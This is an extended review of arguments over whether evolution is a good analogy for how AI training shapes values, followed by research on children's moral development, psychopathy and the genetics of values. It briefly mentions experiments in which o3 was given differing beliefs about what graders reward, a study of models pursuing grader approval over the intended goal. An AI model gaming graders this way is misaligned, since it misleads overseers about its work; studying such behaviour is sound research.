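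In 2022, when predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training, Pope put about 60 percent of the weight on human learning, about 4 percent on evolution, and the rest on other evidence, such as economics and results from machine learning. He later moved much more weight to machine learning. One reason he gave for favoring human learning over evolution is that there are billions of people to study, while humans evolved only once. But those people share almost the same reward circuits and brain design, so they aren't billions of independent tests of how reward produces values. Other species don't add much support for Yudkowsky's side either. No other animal pursues inclusive fitness deliberately, but none of them could represent it.

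### Replies to Pope

Much of Pope's objection is compatible with the basic claim that selecting for something can produce minds that come to understand it and still don't want it. Pope explains why this happened to humans, but humans are still an instance of it. Yudkowsky had also noticed the missing concept by 2007, when he remarked that brains had been able to represent natural selection for less than two centuries. They therefore agree about most of the facts but disagree about whether the cause applies to AI.

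In one exchange, a critic granted that the processes differ but argued that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, is as blind as evolution. It has no separate module of values to work on and responds only to which small changes improve the score. Pope answered that his argument didn't depend on gradient descent being far-sighted, but on evolution having shaped values indirectly, by working on the design of a learner that then formed them. Shard theorists can hardly object to the critic's premise, because they also hold that there is no separate module for values.

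The same critic doubted that early humans lacked the concept, since they surely thought about having many descendants or a powerful family. Pope replied that these concepts are related but not the same, and that a person who values them won't necessarily donate to as many sperm banks as possible. He added that differences in fitness take decades to appear, so any reward that depended on them would arrive too rarely to teach a brain much. The critic is probably right that early humans had something close to the concept. If so, the failure looks more like that of the coin agents, which learned a related goal, than a case where there was nothing to learn.

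*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes Pope's account of culture, which describes animals' learning as vanishing at death. Some songbirds, for instance, learn their songs from older birds. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining one jump in ability doesn't justify discarding evolution as evidence altogether. These replies mostly concern how suddenly an AI's abilities might grow. Pope's point about values doesn't depend on culture and would hold even if he were wrong about why human ability took off.

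*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, objects that the analogy can't be tested because it implies only that a trained mind's preferences will be hard to predict, like the human taste for ice cream or the peacock's tail. As a test, Soares proposes looking for situations where wanting the target and wanting something correlated with it lead to different actions. Højmark and colleagues ran a test of this kind by giving copies of o3 opposite beliefs about what graders reward. But the results of such tests are about particular AI systems, and their meaning doesn't depend on the analogy with evolution.

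In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist points out that engineers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. This is true of the networks' performance, but early humans also performed well by the measure of fitness, so performance in training doesn't establish what a system wants.

### Whether people partly pursue fitness

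Soares argued in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that people confuse a modest claim with a strong one. The modest claim is that humans regularly trade fitness away for other things. In one of his thought experiments, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that finds safe, food-rich places more efficiently, and to adjust your attractiveness to make up for any mates you might lose by no longer enjoying art. Most people would refuse, although a being that cared only about fitness would accept.

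*Some humans are fitness maximizers* disputed this, arguing that some people do plan their whole lives around children, for example by waiting for a better partner at the cost of fertile years. Contraception is also very recent and favours people who actively want children, so selection may still be catching up. Other readers suggested considering whether parents would want many poor and unhappy children if this left them more descendants. Parents who cared about fitness itself should be tempted, but most would be appalled, which suggests that they care about their children's happiness. The author later withdrew the essay, partly because it counted anyone who does their best with limited options and strong fears as an optimiser, however poor the results.

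Sperm banks generally pay donors instead of charging them, which would be strange if men wanted above all to spread their genes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one reader who looked into it found that banks accept only about 1 to 10 percent of applicants, that customers pass over many of those accepted, and that the abstinence rules make it harder to find a partner. Even a man who wanted above all to spread his genes might reasonably not apply. Still, few men ever find out whether they would qualify, which suggests that most don't have this goal.

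In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that fitness describes how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't something selection aims at. A genotype that leaves 1.2 copies of itself per generation becomes a smaller share of the population when another leaves 1.5, even though both are growing in number. On this view, selection favoured particular traits, such as hunger and parental love, which people still have. Sotala concludes that AIs, by analogy, should be likely to do just what their training selected for. One reply accepts the biology but still finds the analogy reasonable. It adds that explicit reasoning about fitness would have been a bad strategy for most of human history, because brains use a lot of energy and mistakes can do serious harm, so a few built-in answers worked better.

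*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and counts humans as a success because there are billions of them. It argues that if intelligence usually led species away from fitness, we should find the remains of clever species that stopped reproducing. However, selection has no threshold at which a population is large enough. A population of billions also doesn't rule out people abandoning their genes altogether next century if they could live better without them.

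Parents' love for their children fits this fairly well. Children were present, visible and easy to form a concept of, so reinforcement could attach values to them, and Pope's account predicts that people will value things like this more often than fitness. Soares thinks parents would still love children who gave up their genomes and moved to silicon, so parental love could continue without any genetic fitness. Turner replied that the history of selection doesn't determine whether "fitness" means copies of DNA or copies of any pattern of information that resembles oneself. It is consistent with both, just as a coin always placed at the end of a level is consistent with the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end.

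### Middle positions

Byrnes, whose earlier criticism of the analogy Pope cites, doesn't find evolution a useful model of AI training either, but he shares some of Soares's expectations. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs the human brain by hand. Ev wants humans to have many descendants, so she gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible reward circuits for sugar, pain and so on. Her position is much closer to an AI developer's than evolution's was, but her humans would still come to care about many things she would have found odd, such as fashions and superstitions. Byrnes thinks the kinds of AI he expects could plausibly turn out similarly.

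Another way to combine the two analogies is to put one inside the other. AI research then corresponds to evolution, since researchers try out designs and reward functions and keep what works, and a single training run corresponds to a lifetime. Humans have one gap between their values and what would maximise their reward, and another between their values and fitness. An AI could have both gaps. Pope insists on the first, which is why someone might refuse the wire that stimulates their sugar circuit. People who find the nested analogy reassuring expect the second to be much smaller for AI, because developers know what they want and can check for it, and evolution could do neither.

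*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes a related suggestion in answer to the book. A breeder who wants gentle dogs breeds the ones that seem gentle and usually gets gentler dogs. The breeder chooses the target, as developers do in AI training. The analogy also keeps a warning about unintended effects, since breeders who selected for flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe. But a breeder still works through genes, once per generation, so the comparison has the same two-level structure that Pope objected to.

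### What the example shows if Pope is right

Even if we accept Pope's whole account, the example shows that "training selected this mind for X" does not imply "this mind wants X". Almost nobody in the debate defends that inference when it is stated plainly, but it is easy to make by accident. The example is also a reason to doubt that a mind will start to care about something once it understands it. Pope's explanation strengthens this point, because if values form only around concepts in use when reward arrives, existing values need not change to include a concept learned later. The same would apply to an AI that learned of some human concern only after its values had settled.

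The evolution example doesn't show how often training fails when the right concept is available from the start. Language models usually have the right concept, so that particular obstacle is absent. The o3 experiments suggest that having the concept isn't enough, because the concept of what a grader will accept was available too.

The evolution example gives even less support to Soares's strong claim. He holds that if an AI's goals contained goodness only the way human values contain fitness, the future would not be very good, because small differences between goals grow when a capable mind pushes them to extremes. Turner replied that this seems to prove too much. He imagined a copy of himself that also valued coffee at about 40 dollars a month, and doubted that the two would become disastrously opposed if they gained great power. Whether a difference is like a taste for coffee or like the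 gap between spreading genes and caring about children depends on the values involved, and one case from biology can't settle what the differences between an AI and its designers would be like.

Shard theory's own comparison also needs more support. Pope argues that people's values have much in common with what they have found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs wouldn't erase dogs from existence after gaining enormous power. This is plausible but is a thought experiment, since no one has ever become that much more capable than other people. Pope also says that people mostly value things that are easy to form concepts of. A reader objected that many people value doing what is right, although philosophers still dispute what that is.

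To make the comparison stronger, shard theorists would have to predict a person's values from a record of that person's rewards, instead of guessing the rewards from the values. They would also need to study people whose reward circuits differ substantially, to separate the general effects of reinforcement from those of human reward circuits. If compassion depends on an inborn social drive, as Byrnes thinks, then ordinary lives show that reinforcement can produce kind people only when that drive is present. Unlike inborn reward circuits, parents and teachers have intentions when they decide what to praise and punish, so how closely children's values match those intentions is a better guide to what AI developers can expect.

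## Whether children acquire moral concepts and moral motivation together

For decades, developmental psychologists have studied how children come to understand honesty and how they come to care about it, but seldom in the same children. Most of the evidence on whether the two develop together therefore comes from comparing studies that used different tasks.

A *moral concept*, such as "unfair" or "cruel", lets a child recognise some actions as wrong for a moral reason. The psychologist Elliot Turiel developed a common test for this, which is to ask children whether an action would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it. A child can tell a moral rule from a convention if they think that hitting would still be wrong, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine. Krettenauer, Malti and Sokol (2008), in *The Development of Moral Emotion Expectancies and the Happy Victimizer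 Phenomenon*, review evidence that children of three or four already judge some actions wrong because they harm the victim, whatever the authorities say.

*Moral motivation* is the influence that moral concepts have on what the child does, especially when acting on them requires a sacrifice. Malti, Gasser and Buchmann (2009) point out that a child can know that a norm is valid and still see it as external, without feeling personally bound by it.

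If one process produces both moral concepts and moral motivation, which is the strongest sense of "together", they should appear at about the same age. Children who are ahead in one should be ahead in the other, and few people, if any, should have only one. If they develop separately, a child could be years ahead in either. Shard theory predicts something in between. Children can learn a concept through prediction, without reward, long before it motivates them, but they can't have a motive before they have the concept it is about. This is hard to test because a toddler who comforts a crying baby needs the concept of being upset but may not need the concept of wrong.

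### Infants and puppets

The earliest evidence comes from infants. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed 6- and 10-month-olds a character trying to climb a hill, a second character pushing it up and a third pushing it down. When the infants could reach for either the second or the third character, 14 of the 16 older infants and all 12 younger ones chose the helper. Infants also preferred a helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to a hinderer. *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (2013) presents such work as support for an inborn "moral core" that would stay essentially intact throughout life and constrain later learning.

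Other laboratories have had trouble getting the same result. In another of Hamlin and Wynn's experiments, in which one puppet helped open a box and another slammed it shut, 75 percent of 9-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues tried twice to reproduce this, with different teams of experimenters, and failed both times (*Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, 2015). Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper (*Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, 2020). If three quarters of infants this age really preferred helpers, a result that low would turn up less than 1 percent of the time.

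The largest test of whether infants prefer helpers to hinderers was a joint project of 37 laboratories on five continents, under the name ManyBabies. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that they tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and could use the data from 567. Of the infants who saw one character help or hinder another, 49.34 percent preferred the helper, about what one would expect by chance.

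Hamlin's group still finds that infants prefer helpers. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested 141 infants over video calls in three experiments. In the first, one puppet always returned a dropped ball and another always took it away, and the infants looked more at the puppet that returned it. When a puppet behaved out of character one time in five, the preference became unreliable, and it vanished if the odd action came first. Woo and colleagues consider the general preference robust because meta-analyses find it even after counting failed replications. However, one of the two meta-analyses they cite dates from 2018, before the ManyBabies result. Any such preference is probably smaller than the first studies suggested, and it probably depends on the procedure.

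Even a large and reliable preference for helpers would do little to show whether children acquire moral concepts and moral motivation together. An infant who reaches for the helper may like the helper without thinking that hindering is wrong, and the infant doesn't have to give anything up in the procedure. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* argues that infants do have moral concepts, and describes experiments in which they no longer favoured an even distribution when the recipients were inert objects. This gives some reason to think infants respond to how someone treats others, but it doesn't distinguish a concept from a liking. The preference also need not be inborn. By six months an infant has had hundreds of experiences of people who bring milk and pick up dropped toys, and reinforcement could have produced a liking for helpful behaviour in general.

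### Toddlers who help

Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello gave better evidence of motivation in 2006, because they looked at what children did. An adult had trouble with something in front of 24 children aged 18 months. For example, he reached unsuccessfully for a clothes peg he had dropped, or bumped into a cupboard with his arms full. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, usually within seconds and before he asked. In matching trials he threw the peg down on purpose, and the children were much less likely to hand it back. He never praised or rewarded them.

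At 18 months, these children were too young to pass Turiel's test. The motive to help therefore seems to come before the moral concepts, which would be a problem for shard theory if the motive were about right and wrong. But the children only needed a concept of what the man was trying to do, and most already had one. They got no reward in the laboratory, but their helping may have been reinforced over the previous year, when parents presumably smiled each time a child handed them something.

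A second experiment by the same researchers bears more directly on reinforcement. Some 20-month-olds received a toy each time they helped, others received praise and others nothing. Once the toys stopped, the children who had received them helped less than the others. If a reward strengthened whatever behaviour came before it, the toys should have made helping more frequent. Shard theorists could answer that a toy strengthens thoughts about toys, so the children learned to hand things over for a prize and lost interest when there was no prize. This is plausible, but it's an explanation after the fact, and psychologists had proposed a version of it, called "overjustification", long before shard theory.

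Toddlers also seem to mind harm they have caused. Researchers test this by rigging an accident so that the child appears to break an experimenter's favourite toy. *The expression of self-conscious emotions* reviews a study in which toddlers who tried to repair the toy or admitted breaking it later helped the experimenter more often and more quickly with something unrelated. A later study found a similar link in children aged two to five. Vaish (2018) calls such early work suggestive but inconclusive. One reason for caution is that a child who tries to mend a toy might be sorry for its owner, or just upset that it broke, without feeling responsible.

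### The happy victimizer

In 1988 Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian reported a result that appears to show children acquiring moral concepts years before moral motivation. They told children a story in which one child pushes another off a swing, then asked how the child who pushed felt. Of the 4-year-olds, 74 percent thought the wrongdoer felt good, compared with 40 percent of 6-year-olds and 10 percent of 8-year-olds (reviewed in Nunner-Winkler and Sodian 2020, in *Moral Emotions and Moral Motivation Beyond Childhood*). Psychologists call this pattern the *happy victimizer*. The young children knew that pushing was wrong, and they expected a bystander to feel sorry for the victim. They judged feelings by what the person had wanted only in the wrongdoer's case.

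Later researchers found flaws in the method. Young children tend to choose happy answers whatever the question, and don't mention a second feeling unless asked. When interviewers pressed for other feelings, 66 percent of 6-year-olds and 88 percent of 8-year-olds named a negative one, but most 4-year-olds still said the wrongdoer was happy, even when the interviewer pointed out that the victim was sad. Children give fewer happy answers when asked how they themselves would feel, but more than half of 5- and 6-year-olds still said they would feel good. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, children judged acts such as stealing chocolate or refusing to share a pencil to be not okay in 99 percent of their answers, yet 42 percent of the feelings they expected to have afterwards were positive.

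One interpretation, which Krettenauer and colleagues call motivational, is that young children know moral rules only as information. They can state a rule and the reason for it but don't yet feel bound by it, so they see no reason why breaking it should feel bad. If this is right, young children are a clear example of moral knowledge without moral motivation, and most develop the motivation by about seven.

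The other interpretation is that the task measures how well children understand emotions. Four-year-olds have recently learned that people are pleased when they get what they want, and they apply only this rule to the wrongdoer. Children don't generally grasp that someone can have two conflicting feelings until about age eight, although infants already seem to have mixed feelings when their mother returns after a short absence. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian complain that others have labelled them supporters of the purely motivational view, although their first paper discussed the result in terms of children's ideas about desire and emotion. They think immature understanding can explain the answers and still affect motivation in real conflicts.

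The evidence from toddlers supports the second interpretation. A child who shows something like guilt about a broken toy at age 2 may say at age 4 that a thief feels great. Feeling bad about doing harm is separate from being able to predict that feeling, and the ability to predict it is closer to knowledge.

The answers do predict behaviour to some extent, though, which suggests that they are related to motivation. *When Being Bad Feels Good* cites a meta-analysis of 42 studies, with over 8,000 participants aged 4 to 20, which found that the feelings children expect after a wrong act are related to antisocial behaviour, about as strongly in young children as in teenagers. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian describe this relation as moderate and the relation to helpful behaviour as small.

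The long-term evidence is less consistent. In a German study that began with about 200 three- and four-year-olds, moral motivation at age 9 was slightly negatively correlated with moral motivation at 18 ($r=-0.21$), while scores at 18 and 23 were positively correlated ($r=0.36$). This may be partly because the researchers used only expected emotions to measure moral motivation in childhood but added moral reasoning later. Another possible reason is that the childhood scores mostly reflect how quickly a child is developing, which is a poor predictor of what that child will care about as an adult.

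The pattern also persists into adulthood in some situations. Among 271 students of economics and business education who read about dilemmas at work, between 31 and 49 percent gave happy-victimizer answers, depending on the dilemma. Answers to one dilemma only weakly predicted answers to another, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.35. Moral motivation that varies this much with the situation is what one would expect if it consists of contextually activated influences. But nobody asked the students whether they accepted the rule, so some may have felt fine about breaking it because they saw nothing wrong in doing so.

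### Half the stickers

A simpler way to compare children's moral concepts with their motivation is to ask what they should do and see what they do. *I Should but I Won't* (Smith, Blake and Harris, 2013) did this with 102 children aged 3 to 8 at a science museum in Boston. Each child received four stickers in a favourite colour. Some children could put any number in an envelope for a child who would come later, while others only said how many they *should* give. In a second study, 59 more children predicted how many they *would* give. The table shows the average number of stickers out of four.

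| Age | Should give | Predicted they would give | Gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

The 3- and 4-year-olds knew the norm, applied it to themselves and mostly justified it in terms of fairness or kindness, but they gave away only half a sticker on average. They didn't excuse this by assuming that other children were selfish, since they guessed that an earlier child had left them nearly three. Nor does weak self-control seem to be the explanation. Older children did better on a self-control test, in which they had to say "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon, but this didn't account for their greater generosity. The most telling evidence against the self-control explanation is that the young children predicted they would keep most of the stickers, whereas children who intended to share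 and then gave in to temptation should have predicted an even split.

Some of the groups were small, and only eleven children aged 3 and 4 actually had stickers to share. That is too few to show how accurate the predictions were, except that the predicted and actual figures both fell well below half. Different children also answered each question, apart from those who shared and then said what another child ought to do. Among these children, 70 percent of the youngest group gave less than they said another child should, compared with 24 percent of the oldest.

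Smith and colleagues conclude that as children get older, they give more weight to the norm of equal sharing when sharing means giving something up. In shard theory's terms, children have the concept of an equal share by three, but it takes another four or five years for that concept to guide their decisions. This counts against the idea that a single process produces the concept and the motive at the same time. The result is consistent with the weaker claim that motives form around concepts a child already has, but it is equally consistent with the two developing separately, because the experiment did not record what happened to the children in those years. If reinforcement produced the change, it may have come from friends who stopped playing with children who would not share.

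In one analysis, Smith and colleagues found that older children more often explained their choice by mentioning fairness, and that age no longer predicted how much a child gave once they controlled for the type of explanation. Because the children explained themselves after choosing, the analysis doesn't establish whether thinking about fairness led to sharing or merely accompanied it. A child who has just given away two stickers will naturally mention fairness, and one who has kept all four will say they wanted them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that other models could account for the same data.

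### Guilt and rule-following at home

Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, has spent decades studying how conscience develops in young children. *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) summarises three long-term studies of about 100 families each, which together cover the first six years of life. The researchers mostly watched children instead of questioning them. They observed how upset a child became after appearing to damage something, and whether the child still followed a parent's rule, such as not touching certain toys, after the parent left the room.

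Children already differed reliably in both respects before their second birthday. The differences were moderately stable from year to year, and children who showed more guilt also tended to follow rules better when alone. So these two parts of what Kochanska calls conscience do develop roughly together, but neither is a moral concept. Kochanska and Aksan treat the understanding of rules and consequences as a third part, which emerges later and depends partly on other influences. The sticker results suggest the opposite order, with children understanding the rule first and acting on it later. The two results don't really conflict, because a 2-year-old who leaves the forbidden toys alone needs only the concept of what a parent doesn't want.

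The earliest sign of conscience, in this account, is *committed compliance*, a child's eagerness to go along with a parent's wishes. Its opposite is compliance that lasts only as long as the parent keeps up the pressure. Toddlers who showed more committed compliance later behaved better when nobody was watching and gave more moral answers to imaginary dilemmas that set their own interests against someone else's.

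In *Guilt in young children* (2002), Kochanska and her co-workers followed 106 children and led them to believe, at 22, 33 and 45 months, that they had damaged something valuable. Children who were generally more fearful showed more guilt, and those who showed more guilt broke fewer rules at 56 months. Children whose mothers relied more on force and threats showed less guilt.

Credit assignment suggests why harsher punishment might not produce more guilt, as it should if punishment simply made the punished act unpleasant to think about. A child who is being shouted at is probably thinking about the parent's anger, so the punishment weakens plans that lead to angry parents. When a parent calmly explains that the other child is crying because of the push, the child who pushed is thinking about the victim as the discomfort arrives. The first child would acquire a motive to avoid getting caught,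 which is only a proxy for the intended concept, while the second would acquire a motive to avoid hurting people. A study in the Netherlands is broadly consistent with this account. *Parental socialization of guilt and shame in early childhood* (Nikolić, Brummelman and colleagues, 2023) found that among 98 children aged two to five, those whose parents were warm and also often talked about thoughts and feelings were quicker to help an experimenter whose toy they seemed to have broken.

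These are correlations, however. Parents may turn to threats because a child shows little remorse, and parents pass on genes as well as discipline, so a family resemblance in values needn't come from upbringing. Children also differ in fearfulness, so the same gentle words may upset one child and leave another unmoved.

Guilt and deliberate self-control can also substitute for each other. In *Guilt and Effortful Control*, Kochanska, Barry and colleagues followed groups of 57 and 99 children from toddlerhood. Among children who felt little guilt, those with poor self-control were more disruptive later. Among children prone to guilt, self-control made little difference. Kochanska and colleagues suggest that guilt works automatically, because memories of past wrongdoing bring back the bad feeling before the child has to decide anything. This mechanism is very close to a shard, and it is the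 best fit between this literature and shard theory. It fits ordinary conditioning equally well, and most psychologists would call it that.

### Psychopathy

If reinforcement ties moral concepts to motives, a person who lacks the relevant reward or penalty might learn the concepts without ever caring about them. The psychologist James Blair proposed a similar explanation of psychopathy, a personality pattern of callousness, lack of remorse and persistent antisocial behaviour, in 1995.

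Blair started from reports that many animals break off an attack when their opponent shows submission. He suggested that people have a similar inborn mechanism that makes them uneasy and inclined to stop when they notice signs of distress, such as a sad face or crying. Suppose a small boy grabs a toy and his sister cries. Her crying triggers the unease while he is thinking about grabbing. After enough such occasions, the thought of grabbing triggers it even when she isn't there. Breaking a convention, such as talking in class, seldom makes anyone cry, so the thought of doing so doesn't come to trigger unease. On Blair's account, this is how children come to treat moral rules as different from conventions, and a child with a weak response to distress would not learn to do so in this way.

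In shard theory's terms, this is reinforcement by an inborn penalty, and it resembles the friend's smile except that the smile is a reward. The case matters because Blair's mechanism is supposed to produce both a moral motive and a moral concept. If it fails, both should be missing, and a psychopath would then be a poor example of someone who knows right from wrong but doesn't care.

Blair's first results supported this. He used Turiel's questions to compare 10 psychopaths with 10 other patients in secure hospitals in England. The psychopaths did not distinguish moral from conventional offences and were less likely to mention the victim's suffering. Oddly, they treated conventional offences as though no authority could permit them. Blair suspected they were trying to show how much they had reformed, so the test may have measured their wish to make a good impression as well as their moral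 concepts.

To get round this, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) told 109 prisoners in advance how many of the listed acts most people considered morally wrong, so that condemning everything was no longer a good strategy. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser, 2010) found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. A 2018 meta-analysis found that psychopathy was only weakly related to moral judgement.

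On balance this favours the view that the concepts survive where the motive is weak, which is evidence against one signal building both. It is compatible with a version of Blair's account in which distress supplies the motive and ordinary learning supplies most of the concept. But someone could sort a list of acts correctly by remembering what other people condemn, much as a person with no sense of smell can learn which foods others find disgusting. These studies also compared adults, most of them prisoners, at a single time, so they can't show whether the concept or the motive failed first in childhood, or whether the motive was ever there.

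### Whether a sincere moral judgement must motivate

Philosophers have long worried about the person who merely repeats what others condemn. *Internalists* hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily at least somewhat moved to do it. *Externalists* hold that a person can make the judgement without having the motive, even if most people have both. If the strongest form of internalism is true, no experiment is needed to settle whether children acquire moral judgement before moral motivation, because a child who isn't moved at all hasn't really made the judgement.

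The internalist R. M. Hare said that people who seem to make moral judgments without caring about them are using moral words in inverted commas, to mean that an act is what others call wrong. David Brink, an externalist, replied that we can easily imagine an *amoralist*, who agrees that an act is wrong in the same sense as everyone else but asks why that should matter. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith took a middle position, arguing that someone who judges an act right will be motivated to do it unless they are practically irrational, for instance through depression or weakness of will.

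The sticker experiment puts some pressure on all of them. The 3-year-olds said they should share, gave fairness as the reason and calmly predicted that they wouldn't. This isn't obviously weakness of will, and a 3-year-old seems rather young to be using "should" in an inverted-commas sense. But internalists only require *some* motivation. Of the 58 children of all ages who had stickers to share, 34 gave at least one, and an internalist can say that the other 24 also wanted to be fair but wanted the stickers more. An internalist can give the same reply about psychopaths. Experiments can measure how strongly a judgement motivates, but it's hard to see how one could show that it doesn't motivate at all.

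Shard theory defines knowing as accuracy and caring as influence on decisions, and so sides with externalism. It therefore has to answer Smith's main argument against externalism, which starts from the observation that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motives reliably change too. If a friend persuades a voter on moral grounds to stop supporting one party, the voter will usually want to vote for the other, without any new reward for doing so. An externalist has to explain this by a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith thinks such a desire would be a kind of fetish, because good people care about their friends or about fairness directly, not merely as instances of doing right.

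Shard theory could allow a child to have one motive about fair shares and another about being good. Children hear "good" and "naughty" applied to many different acts, usually with approval or disapproval, so the general concept would be active more often than any particular one and should receive credit each time. An argument could change the motive about being good at once, while the motive about fair shares changed more slowly. The 7-year-old who puts two stickers in the envelope could be acting on either motive.

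## Evidence from brains and genes

When generous parents have a generous child, they may have praised sharing at the right moments, or they may have passed on genes that make a child easily moved by other people's disappointment. Shard theory gives genes only an indirect part in this, and Pope and Turner base that view on three assumptions about the brain:

- The cortex, the folded outer layer where people store much of what they learn, starts out with random local connections.
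- The brain learns by prediction.
- The brain learns by reward, which comes from circuits that genes specify.

The evidence for the two kinds of learning is fairly strong. The visual cortex of Zhong's mice reorganised without any reward, although this doesn't prove that they learned by prediction. For reward, a 2024 Alignment Forum review of the theory, also titled *Shard Theory*, retells how a misplaced electrode led to the finding that rats with an electrode in that spot would press a lever to stimulate themselves until they were exhausted, ignoring food and water even when starving. The rats would behave this way if the stimulation strengthened whatever came before it, but also if they simply wanted the stimulation.

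### How random the cortex is

Byrnes offers one argument for the assumption about the cortex, based on how much information genes and synapses can hold. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, enough for about 6 billion bits, while a commenter in the debate put the capacity of an adult's synapses at around $10^{15}$ bits. That is more than 100,000 times as much, so genes can't specify each connection individually. But genes could still produce intricate structure from compact instructions, as a short computer program can draw an intricate picture. The comparison therefore limits how much unpredictable detail genes can supply, but leaves room for thousands of inborn circuits.

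In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller disputed shard theory's assumption that the cortex is locally random at the start. He cited brain-imaging studies in which genetic differences between people affected the wiring and insulation of nerve fibres throughout the cortex. Byrnes replied in the discussion under it that Miller had overlooked the word "locally". Byrnes thinks the large-scale wiring plan of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate. He compares the cortex to an image-recognition network whose designers choose the number of layers and how they connect but set the starting numbers at random, so the network still has to learn what a dog looks like.

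This reply removes the conflict with the imaging studies but makes the assumption harder to test, because those studies don't show which neuron connects to which within a small patch. Turner said that the account of how shards form doesn't depend on the assumption, but that if the assumption were false, he would suspect that evolution had found other complicated ways to shape values, and he would trust the account less.

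### Why genes might be unable to point to a concept

*Information inaccessibility* is the claim that the genome cannot locate learned concepts in the brain and so cannot attach values to them directly. Turner argued for it in July 2022, in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, using the fear of death:

1. People learn their concept of death, like the rest of their world model, and store it mainly in the cortex.
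2. Because the cortex starts out locally random, the neurons that come to represent death differ from person to person, and nothing fixes them in advance.
3. An inborn circuit that made people afraid whenever they thought about death would need a connection to those neurons.
4. Genes supply the recipe for inborn circuits before a person has any concept of death.
5. So genes can't directly specify a circuit that switches on when a person thinks about death and stays off otherwise.

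Byrnes makes the same point by imagining a genetic program meant to instill a fear of death by connecting neuron number 89,642 in everyone's temporal lobe to the brain's fear circuits. Young children may not know that death exists, and some cultures might divide it into two concepts, so the program would often connect the wrong neuron.

Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of family, cheating on a partner or being scammed. The senses are different because the nerve cells leading from the eye are in predictable places, so genes could wire a detector for cute faces to them and have it trigger reward.

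If the argument is right, the fear of death needs another explanation. Pope argues that people fear death because they already want many things and can see that death would prevent them. He says he would also hate to have his arm turned into a balloon animal, though no gene specifies that aversion. He adds that children often have to be told that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep, whereas an inborn fear should appear as soon as they understand what death is.

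The weakest step is the inference that genes can't specify the circuit because nothing fixes the concept's location in advance. A circuit might be able to locate the concept after it forms. One commenter imagined genes that in effect stored ten pictures of trees and, once the brain had developed, connected to whichever neuron responded to them most strongly. Death could similarly be identified as whatever follows serious illness and resembles dreamless sleep. Turner replied that most of these clues are also learned concepts, so genes would have the same difficulty locating them, and that schemes of this kind tend to fail when engineers try them.

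Newly hatched chicks provide a real example. A crude inborn circuit detects something large moving nearby, which is nearly always a parent. While the circuit is active, the chick learns what that object looks like, and afterwards it follows only that object. Because the circuit is crude, a chick can also imprint on a human or even a glider. The commenter who proposed this mechanism called it *proxy matching* and thought it could also explain jealousy and empathy. Turner and Pope accept imprinting but don't count it as an exception to their claim, because it starts from what the chick sees. Turner could not think of any crude signal that would reliably pick out the concept of being cheated.

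Another reader of the essay described two ways a crude cue could work. The cue might help connect a learned concept to an inborn circuit, so that the concept alone later activates the circuit. Or the cue might only trigger reward, and reinforcement would then build decisions around whatever concepts were active. Shard theory needs the second way, which is how the friend's smile works in CHAI's example. The reader expected both to be real, and imprinting alone doesn't show which is more common.

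Concepts might also form in roughly the same positions relative to one another, so that genes could target them by location. Turner replied that people born blind develop a very different arrangement of brain areas yet care about other people as much as anyone does. A commenter doubted that this was decisive, since nobody knows how the arrangement of brain areas relates to the way the brain represents a person. Turner put the chance that genes directly access several interesting mental events at under 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after talking with the researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3 percent. He lowered it partly because of an old argument that chicks' pecking isn't simply innate, because it develops from movements they make inside the egg. This seems a rather weak reason, since those movements may themselves be inborn.

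### Values that run in families

Miller's main objection starts from twin studies. Identical twins share all their genetic variants and fraternal twins share about half. If $r_I$ and $r_F$ are the correlations between identical and between fraternal twins on some trait, a simple estimate of its *heritability* is

$$h^2 = 2\,(r_I - r_F).$$

If identical twins correlate at 0.45 on some measure of kindness and fraternal twins at 0.25, the heritability is 0.40. The remaining 0.05 of the identical twins' similarity would come from growing up in the same family. The other 0.55 of the variation would come from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

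Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits, with data from more than 14 million twin pairs. The average heritability was 0.49, and the shared family environment usually had a negligible effect. The "Big Five" personality traits, which include how much people value company, order or compassion, have an average heritability of about 0.40. He also reports mild to moderate heritability for political, religious and moral values. Across 476 heritability estimates for behaviour in other animals, the average was 0.24.

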